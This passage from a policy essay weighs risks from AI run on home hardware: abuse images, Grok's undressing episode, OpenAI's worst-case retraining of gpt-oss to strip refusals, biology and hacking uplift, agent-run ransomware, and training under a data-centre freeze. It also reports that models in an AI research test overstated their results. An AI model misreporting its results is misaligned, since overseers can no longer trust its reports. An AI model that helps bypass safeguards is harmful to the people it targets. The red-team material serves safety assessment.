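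Once the law is in force, police will still have to find the models. The Act lets border officers who reasonably suspect that a device holds abuse material require the traveler to unlock it. A scan takes about 15 seconds but recognizes only images already in a police database. It would miss a newly generated image that was never shared, though a suspicious officer could still seize the device for a full examination.

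Investigators often find people who run image generators locally through what they do online. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of abuse images. Police had learned of him because Instagram reported his account for sending such images to a teenager. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material when no real child appears in it. The charges of making and distributing the images stood, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

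The European Union was still negotiating its own law in March 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

### Grok in January 2026

Hosted services can also do great damage when their operators choose weak safeguards. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The images appeared publicly, often as replies to the victim's own post.

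The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted in 11 days. From this it estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of these would not meet the legal definition of abuse material, so the number isn't comparable with the 6,310 images the IWF confirmed in half a year. But the IWF did find criminal images of girls that users of a hidden forum said they had made with Grok.

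Grok's users needed no graphics card or technical skill, and they had a ready audience. Computing power does not explain the scale of Grok's output, since a few dozen RTX 3060s could generate 3 million small pictures in 11 days.

Because one company, xAI, ran Grok, outsiders could press it to make changes that applied to every user, which is impossible with a downloaded model. xAI first limited image requests on X to paying users, and in mid-January it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. Reporters could still get around some of the new limits weeks later.

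This weakens the argument that keeping AI on company servers prevents such abuse. A server's owner has the means to prevent it but still has to use them, and new rules try to require that. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes duties in the UK's Act for chatbots like Grok to protect users from illegal content.

### Old models are enough

The lag between frontier models and those that run on home computers offers no protection against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A model from 2022 was good enough to cause the harm, and it runs on graphics cards that were already old when it came out. The lag does give defenders some time against many other feared uses of AI, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, because more capable models are more dangerous for those uses. An offender with an image generator also needs no laboratory or long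 chain of steps that all have to succeed.

A halt to building AI data centers, or even to all training in them, would therefore barely affect this kind of abuse. It might prevent future generators from becoming more realistic, especially at video, but existing ones would keep working. Stopping people from using those would require searching private computers.

As with other risks of local models, safeguards against this harm have to be in place before the weights are public. Developers have had trouble testing these safeguards because generating abuse images is a crime even in a safety test. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that most companies have had to rely on indirect methods. The UK's Act allows ministers to authorize selected organizations to test models directly, under strict conditions. Such tests could lead a developer to fix a model or keep its weights private, but only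 if the developer runs them before release.

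## OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model that runs at home

Helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks requires a much more capable model than making abuse images. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight language models with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. Before the release, it trained a private version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. That version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on most tests and only slightly better than the open models of the time.

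According to OpenAI, the smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory, and the larger one runs on a single data-center GPU with 80 GB. About 41 million gaming cards can therefore hold the smaller model, and Windows Central's *OpenAI Unveils Two New AI Models* reports that it also works on laptops with 16 GB of ordinary memory. No gaming card can hold the larger model, because its 120 billion weights need at least 60 GB even at 4 bits each. The larger model fits on a Mac Studio with 96 GB or on a DGX Spark. A gaming PC with enough ordinary memory can also run it by offloading, which works fairly well because gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model.

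OpenAI tested only the larger model. The smaller one is less capable, so the results are probably an upper limit for what an ordinary gaming card could do with gpt-oss.

### An attacker with a million dollars

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates are of little use for judging a model whose users can train the refusals away. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Nobody could do that much training on a gaming card, but if the attacker published the retrained model, it would run on the same home machines as the original.

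| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a closed model | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on four outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Open models of mid-2025 | Usually the best, by a small margin | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on one set of written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | No human scores |

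The outside tests came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The private version averaged about 3 to 5 points higher on them than DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, and the other open models could also have scored higher with the same training. The comparison therefore probably overstates the added risk from gpt-oss.

The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These are general weaknesses rather than gaps in its knowledge of security. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

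An attacker can partly make up for a weak model by trying many times. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching a downloaded program for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but on a live network the failures would probably attract attention.

### What "High" means

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below "High" risk in both areas. In biology, a model is rated "High" if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they could get without it.

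OpenAI has not published the test scores that would put a model in the High category. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the plan for the test and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. When METR asked for clear criteria for High, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though METR did not change its conclusions.

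Outsiders therefore have good evidence that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall, but much less evidence that o3 was safe to publish. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. In July 2025, the month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology.

### Written answers and laboratory work

These biology tests consist mostly of written questions. Someone with the right answers still has to obtain materials and do delicate work by hand. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between scores on such tests and actual danger. A high score may overstate the danger, since a model can answer questions about a procedure correctly and still explain it badly. A low score is more reassuring, because a model that can't find mistakes in a written procedure is unlikely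 to be much help when an experiment fails.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that tested whether AI models help people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked on laboratory tasks without written procedures. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly.

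Many people took this as evidence that practical skill is the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chats and notebooks and found that wrong advice was part of the problem. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method:

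- original count: 12 ÷ 56 = 21% succeeded at the hands-on step
- new count: 12 ÷ 29 = 41% succeeded

The second figure could be too high for everyone, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, it leaves more room for better models to help. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

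The trial is more reassuring about home hardware than about the frontier. It tested the best models of mid-2025. Models that run on one gaming card are roughly 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, so the best home models probably reached that general level during 2026, though they may give better or worse advice on this work than the tested models did.

Another controlled study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), tested 57 novices only on work done on paper or a computer, so it can't settle how much practical skill matters.

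### Each release compared with the last

OpenAI's conclusion relied partly on other open models already being almost as capable. The next developer can use gpt-oss to make the same argument. If, for example, each new model scores 3 points higher than the best existing open model, and each developer considers that increase too small to matter, the best open model will score 30 points higher after ten releases.

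Developers do judge a new model's risk by comparing it with existing open models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) supports releasing a Meta programming model by showing that it did no better than gpt-oss-120b and two other open models. In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means the model makes no material difference compared with similar open models.

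By then those models were scoring far above the human reference points. Reflection AI ran 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, on SecureBio's tests:

| Test | Human reference | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 43–59% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 48–61% |

Both reference points are above the median score of experts who answered questions in their own fields. Every model passed both, but that doesn't mean any of them could replace an expert in a laboratory. The top five models were within one percentage point of each other on the pathogen test, so the test no longer separates the best models well.

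The comparison is reasonable for a single developer, because refusing to publish a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally capable one. But a government that can set rules for all developers also needs an absolute limit. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of small steps could take open models to High without any obvious jump.

### A release that OpenAI cannot undo

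Nobody can recall published weights, so OpenAI could not fix anything its test had missed. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small sets of training examples and simple agent software, and say that better versions of either might have made the model more capable. They also assumed an attacker working alone. METR notes that the test did not cover the possibility that a biology company extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights, which others could adapt further.

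Removing dangerous material from the training data might offer some lasting protection, because the user can't restore the missing knowledge by removing the model's refusals. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss and also cut its use of several biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that reduction. More thorough filtering could have a larger effect.

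The test, however, assumed a much richer and more skilled attacker than the typical owner of a gaming PC, and gave that attacker OpenAI's own training methods. An amateur would struggle to do better even a year later. They would also gain more by downloading a newer model than by improving gpt-oss. In late 2026, the inability to recall a released model therefore matters more for gpt-oss's successors than for gpt-oss itself.

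### Catching up with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against helping people make biological and similar weapons. It requires these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but Ho and Berg quote its explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". If a model that runs at home is now equally capable, people can download a model that a leading developer would not have offered without extra protection.

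Models that run at home have probably caught up with the best models of mid-2025 in general ability, since Qwen3.8-27B answers science questions better than any of those models did. Larger open models have gone further. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the Chinese model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after Opus 4. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a gaming card, and CAISI ran it on data-center chips.

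The evidence on biology is less clear. OpenAI's private version of gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests in 2025, and o3 is only a month older than Opus 4. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47.7% on the molecular biology test in Reflection AI's comparison. The programmer antirez runs a 2-bit version of that model on a laptop, but Reflection AI did not test a copy compressed that heavily, and compression tends to erode obscure factual knowledge first.

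Opus 4 may also have been unusually good at biology. When SecureBio tested a newer model in 2026, it found that Opus 4 was still one of the two best models on the molecular biology and pathogen tests, after excluding the questions each model refused to answer. But Opus 4 and the other leading model each refused 35% to 90% of the questions on these tests, and the ones they answered may have been easier. Models that run at home are probably near Opus 4's level in biology, but no direct comparison has established that they match it.

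Open-weight models have clearly weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though it did not check whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models, which refused from under 10% to almost 100% of dangerous questions. No open-weight model came close to the highest refusal rates.

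Frontier models may be improving more slowly on these tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological ability. That could mean that open models will soon catch up completely, or that the tests have become too easy to show further progress.

### Hacking since gpt-oss

Open models have improved much more visibly at hacking. In 2025 neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete OpenAI's simulated network attacks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. On AISI's 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended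 company networks by itself once someone has directed it and given it access.

AISI's simulations have no defenders watching for intruders, so attacks are easier there than against a careful organization. Both models are also far too large for a gaming graphics card, although linked Macs have run earlier Kimi models with a trillion weights.

A criminal has little financial reason to buy those Macs, though private hardware has the advantage of secrecy. AISI estimates that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' own prices, compared with $85 for the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

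Criminals have used AI agents in ransomware attacks. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a server that one gang member had left open to the internet. A person chose the targets and approved sensitive steps, while an agent program called OpenCode helped with reconnaissance and tools and kept notes from one session to the next. Most of the attempts failed. The successful ones relied on leaked passwords and one known flaw the victims had not fixed.

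The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports another operation that targeted an estimated 62 organizations. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an agent.

These cases are poor evidence about home hardware because OpenCode is only the software around a model, and it can connect to a company's server as easily as to a model on the user's own machine. A confirmed criminal attack with a locally run model is harder to find. The closest case is PromptLock, a ransomware program that the security company ESET discovered in August 2025. It was designed to have gpt-oss-20b write its attack scripts through software for running models locally, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

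### Risks by ability and scale

Some harms need only an old model, while others need the newest models or a great many copies. The table roughly classifies these harms for late 2026.

| Harm | Ability needed | Copies needed | Home hardware that can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | An image generator from 2022 | One | Most gaming cards |
| Scam messages and routine help with hacking | A language model from 2025 or earlier | One or a few | A 16 GB gaming card |
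| An attack on a small, weakly defended network | The best open models of mid-2026 | One | Several linked Macs |
| Attacks on many networks, or on well-defended ones | The newest closed models, if any | Possibly thousands | None yet |
| Helping a novice make a biological weapon | Unknown, probably above the models of mid-2025 | One | Any machine that can run a capable enough model |

The middle rows will change as smaller models improve. Speed is not a serious obstacle to a single attack, because an attacker with a good enough model could wait. Processing 100 million tokens would take about a day at the reading speed one user measured for a small Qwen model on a 16 GB gaming card.

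Scale matters more for the worst cyberattacks. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from skilled groups that use AI to expand their operations. Such a group needs to run many agents at once, before defenders fix the flaws the agents exploit. A few gaming cards can't run that many, but a large criminal group could rent servers or use stolen computing power.

A shortage of hardware offers almost no protection against biological weapons, because a novice working on one project needs only one copy of a model and can wait minutes for an answer. The remaining obstacles are the model's ability, the laboratory work and access to materials. If a future open model that fits on a 16 GB card can guide a novice through the laboratory work, about 41 million existing cards will be able to run it.

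## Whether home hardware could keep AI advancing if data centers were frozen

If companies' data centers stopped producing new models, people would have to find ways to train with much less compute for AI to keep advancing on home hardware. Whether that would matter depends on the kind of freeze. A construction freeze stops companies from building AI data centers, while a training freeze stops them from training new models in the ones they already have.

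### A construction freeze

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, required federal approval of AI products before release and kept data centers from raising people's electricity bills. The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware, so it would not cover a gaming PC. It would also ban exports of computing hardware to AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

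The proposed data center moratorium is far from becoming law. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported on July 1 that a House committee would soon vote on data center legislation without a moratorium in it. The House version of the moratorium bill has been in committee since June (LegiScan, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House members called for a moratorium (*Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, Times Republican, 2026). The House and Senate bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so supporters would have to reintroduce them. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could also veto them.

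New York already has a narrower freeze. In July, its governor imposed a moratorium of up to a year on new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Legislatures in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centers (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

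None of these measures would stop anyone from training a model. At 40% of its rated speed, Colossus 2, the largest existing data center, could do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, roughly the amount of computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. Even a new site just under New York's limit could hold about 55,000 H100-equivalents and finish such a run in nine months.

Home hardware would hardly matter if every country stopped building data centers. Suppose the world's data centers stayed at 38 million H100-equivalents. If gamers added 3 million H100-equivalents a year and never retired an old card, their cards would take more than ten years to catch up. A freeze might make gaming cards cheaper, because memory makers would have fewer AI chips to supply, but the companies with data centers would keep their lead.

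### One card for one year

A training freeze would be much harsher, and the moratorium bills don't propose one. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues comes closer, though it would still allow smaller training runs. If governments stopped all training in data centers but left private computers alone, the world's gaming cards would become the main hardware left for training. In a year at 40% of its rated speed, one RTX 5090 does:

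209.5 trillion FLOP/s × 40% × 31.5 million seconds = 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is close to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that wrote fluent but often nonsensical text. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 190,000 times larger.

Algorithmic progress narrows this gap by reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by the same factor every year, the wait until one card can meet it in a year of training is:

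years = log(190,000) ÷ log(yearly factor)

This gives a wait of 11 years if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, 5 years if it falls 10-fold, and 3 years if it falls 60-fold. Using ten cards instead of one shortens the wait by about two years at the 3-fold rate and one year at the 10-fold rate. A crowd as large as Folding@home's, which might manage 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, would still wait four years at the 3-fold rate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing speed per dollar, which would cut the 11-year wait to 9 years as better cards became available.

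### How fast the requirement has fallen

The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, 2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale of ability and estimated about 6-fold.

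The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of ability, the paper measures how quickly the least computation needed to reach it fell between 2023 and 2025. Averaging the levels with weights chosen by judgment gives a 60-fold reduction per year, while taking the median gives 16-fold. MIRI forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year.

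Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives 10-fold as its best guess. The table converts each estimate into the wait for a single RTX 5090.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Range given | Years until one card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 11 (3 to 30) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 7 (3 to 18) |
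| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 5 (3 to 18) |
| MIRI, forecast | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 4 (2 to 18) |

The ranges are wide because there are few data points and companies rarely publish how much computation they used. Estimates based on a single pair of models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took about a fifth of the computation to train. At that pace, the computation required would fall 240-million-fold in a year. Comparing models released further apart gives a more plausible rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on the MMLU knowledge test, which Epoch AI translates into a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain per year.

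MIRI's figures also measure how quickly it becomes cheaper to match an ability that some model already has. Matching an ability is easier than reaching a new one, partly because a developer can train on the better model's answers. In a training freeze, nobody would be producing better models to copy.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The formula assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate without large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers tried to account for the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements to measure how much computation each one saved. Together, the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than 10-fold. Adding other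 researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixtures of experts brought the total to 76-fold.

Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger:

- **The Transformer.** This design, published in 2017, underlies today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In the experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending that trend to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a 352-fold saving.
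- **Chinchilla scaling.** In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting this saves another 3.7-fold at the same scale.

Everything else contributed 2.6-fold, bringing the total to about 3,400-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year. Much of that measured progress required no new ideas. As developers used the same Transformer in larger runs, its lead over the LSTM grew, and this was counted as algorithmic progress. If a freeze stopped runs from growing, this part of the progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

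A home user would still benefit from the Transformer. The 76-fold total applies to runs of around 10^15 FLOP. One card running for a year provides more than a million times that much compute, or about a fifth of what was used in the run behind the 3,400-fold figure. But a freeze might prevent the discovery of the next improvement of this kind, because its advantage might not show up in any experiment small enough to run at home.

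The evidence has a serious gap, though, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights. Epoch AI points out that the large-scale figures extend the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reasoning training and did not run their own experiments on training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress, since models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

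### GPT-2 again, for $73

A more direct test is to train a model as capable as GPT-2 with today's methods, since GPT-2 itself took about one card-year. Nanochat, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, does this in three hours on eight H100s for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. One RTX 5090 is fast enough at arithmetic to do the same job in about five days.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes roughly guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, and 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, one card would need 18 years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 2.1-fold rate from Gundlach and colleagues, it would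 need 16 years.

These figures seem more relevant to a training freeze than the faster estimates of 3 or 5 years, because they depend less on having newer and larger models to copy. They could still be too optimistic, because researchers with data centers made many of the improvements. Byrnes also expects the gains from software tuning to run out, since a chip can't exceed 100% of its rated speed.

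One card may also have too little memory to train the model. A common rule from the Chinchilla work is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. With 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP of compute, this gives a model with 4.7 billion weights trained on 93 billion tokens. Ordinary training would take 75 GB of memory, more than twice what an RTX 5090 has, though offloading could make up the difference. At 2 bits per weight, the model could store at most about 1.2 GB of information. Better algorithms might let it reason as well as a frontier model, but it could not store as many facts and would have to look up the rest.

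### Discoveries that would fit on one card

Researchers who could run experiments only on home hardware might still find many new ideas. Barnett (2025) estimated the computation used for experiments in the original papers behind 36 innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training computation, and about half with no more than eight H100s, which equal 38 RTX 5090s in arithmetic speed. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

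Barnett's figures also make it possible to count the innovations within reach of one RTX 5090 in a year:

| Experiments in the original paper | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Within one card-year | 12 | The Transformer, the AdamW training method, FlashAttention |
| Little enough arithmetic, but tested on many chips at once | 9 | ZeRO and other ways to divide training among chips |
| More than one card-year | 15 | Chinchilla scaling, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |

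One RTX 5090 could do all the arithmetic behind the Transformer paper in five and a half days, and an average gaming card would need about a month. A few of the other eleven papers might need more memory than a gaming card has, but people without data centers would have little use for most of the nine that required many chips. Small experiments also don't need fast connections between machines, so millions of people could run different ones at the same time.

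The more recent innovations are much less encouraging for home researchers. All eight from 2024 took more than one card-year. One exceeded that by only a few percent, but the other seven took between 25 and 146 card-years each. Barnett finds that the computation used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Part of that growth may reflect the hardware available to researchers, some of whom could have managed with less.

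A discovery also takes more compute than Barnett's totals suggest, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier research it built on, and later work to confirm that the idea holds up in larger models. The totals also cover only the main stage of training, not the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much compute each one saved. The two innovations they found most important took very different amounts of compute to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer took less than a week on one card, and the design clearly beat older ones even in small tests. Those behind Chinchilla scaling took 40 card-years, and its benefit was small until training runs became very large. A training freeze would therefore probably not prevent another discovery like the Transformer, but it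 could easily prevent one like Chinchilla scaling. How much progress continued would depend on which kind of discovery came next, which nobody can know in advance.

Some ideas that look good in small experiments also fail in large ones. An OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI, reported seeing this often. Such failures wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a better small model. Other ideas fail in small experiments but work in large ones. Epoch AI suggests that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason step by step would have been a waste of time. Researchers who could train only models of that size might have given up on the idea.

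### Speed contests and automated experiments

The NanoGPT speed contest shows that research on a small budget can be productive. Contestants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s, as fast as they can. The starting program took 45 minutes in 2024, and by early 2025 the record was under 3 minutes, equivalent to less than two hours on an RTX 5090. Muon, one of the methods that helped set the records, also worked at a much larger scale when the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train the trillion-weight Kimi K2.

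Home researchers might not be able to keep up the pace of a 15-fold gain in less than a year, because the starting program was far from optimal and some of the improvements apply only to this model on these chips. Byrnes mentions that just installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software the program runs on, made one record 9% faster.

AI can do some of this work itself. In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent edits a small model's training program, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the result is better. After about two days it had found around 20 useful changes, which together cut the time needed to train a larger model to GPT-2's level by 11%. Someone with a gaming PC could run the same loop, though the agent Karpathy used was a commercial model on a company's servers.

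Inventing a new method is harder than tuning an existing program. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

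At nanochat's rental price of about $3 per H100-hour, each $1,000 of experiments would take an RTX 5090 about two months. A home researcher repeating the test would therefore need many cards or a lot of time, and would probably have to rely on a weaker model for the reasoning. This is one test of a few models, and AI's research ability is improving quickly, so the result is weak evidence about a freeze that begins several years from now.

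### Models already downloaded when the freeze begins

Nobody would have to start from GPT-2's level. Training Qwen3-32B took about 2,700 card-years, and anyone who has downloaded it already has the result. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on graduate-level science questions. By that measure, home users already have a model as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, without training anything themselves. It is harder to say how far they could improve on the models they have.

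Home users could do a good deal with fine-tuning. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one estimate is that the first reasoning models brought about the same benefit as 10 times more training computation. That improvement came from training existing models further and letting them think for longer, both of which are possible at home on a small scale. But in the experiments on single gaming cards, reinforcement learning mostly improved particular skills.

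People could also use the largest open models to improve small ones through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% as much computation to train. If the same percentage applied to Qwen3-32B, distillation would take about 80 card-years, or a year on 80 RTX 5090s if they could work together efficiently. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, though. Distillation also mainly moves ability from a large model to a small one, so it can't keep advancing AI once the small models have learned what they can from the largest ones available.

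That ceiling depends on whether the freeze also covers inference. If companies could still sell access to their best closed models, people could train home models on the answers, even where the companies' terms forbid it. They could also have the closed models propose and program experiments to run on their own cards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could bring rapid algorithmic progress "through inference alone". In that case, a freeze that covered only training would leave the most useful part of the data centers running. The October test suggests that current models are not good enough at inventing methods for this approach to replace large-scale research, but they could already make a human researcher with a gaming card more productive.

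### Byrnes's case for a gaming card

Everything so far concerns language models and gradual improvements to them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the main danger is a different kind of learning algorithm, which he thinks researchers will eventually find. He expects it to be able to found and run a large company without help, and doesn't expect language models to become able to do that, however much computation developers use. He thinks training the new algorithm from scratch to human level will take "something like one consumer gaming GPU".

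Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units and seems to use much the same learning method throughout. The instructions for building a brain must fit in the human genome, so the method can't be extremely complicated. Yet people with the same basic brain design invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that no one has discovered yet.

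He estimates the computation at a thousandth of what developers were using to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, had 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is about one card-year. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed.

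If Byrnes is right, a training freeze in data centers would offer little protection, because tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train such a system. He thinks turning the first impressive version into superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of work. He guesses that the discovery is 5 to 25 years away.

The brain is good evidence that learning can be far more efficient than it is in today's language models, which need much more text than any person reads. It is weaker evidence that gaming cards would be powerful enough, because estimates of the operations per second needed to do what a brain does differ by several orders of magnitude. Knowing that the brain works also doesn't show how to copy its method, and Byrnes himself notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced a way to do so. He also forecasts that language models will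 fall short, but their rapid progress since he made that forecast, including proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, counts against it.

Even if such an algorithm exists, its first working version would probably be inefficient. Data centers would normally be able to run it first, which might give governments some warning before it fitted on a gaming card. A training freeze would remove both the companies' advantage and the warning. It might also draw more researchers toward efficient designs. Barnett's 2025 study makes the point that limits on computing power in general could have this effect.

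### Whether to restrict research as well

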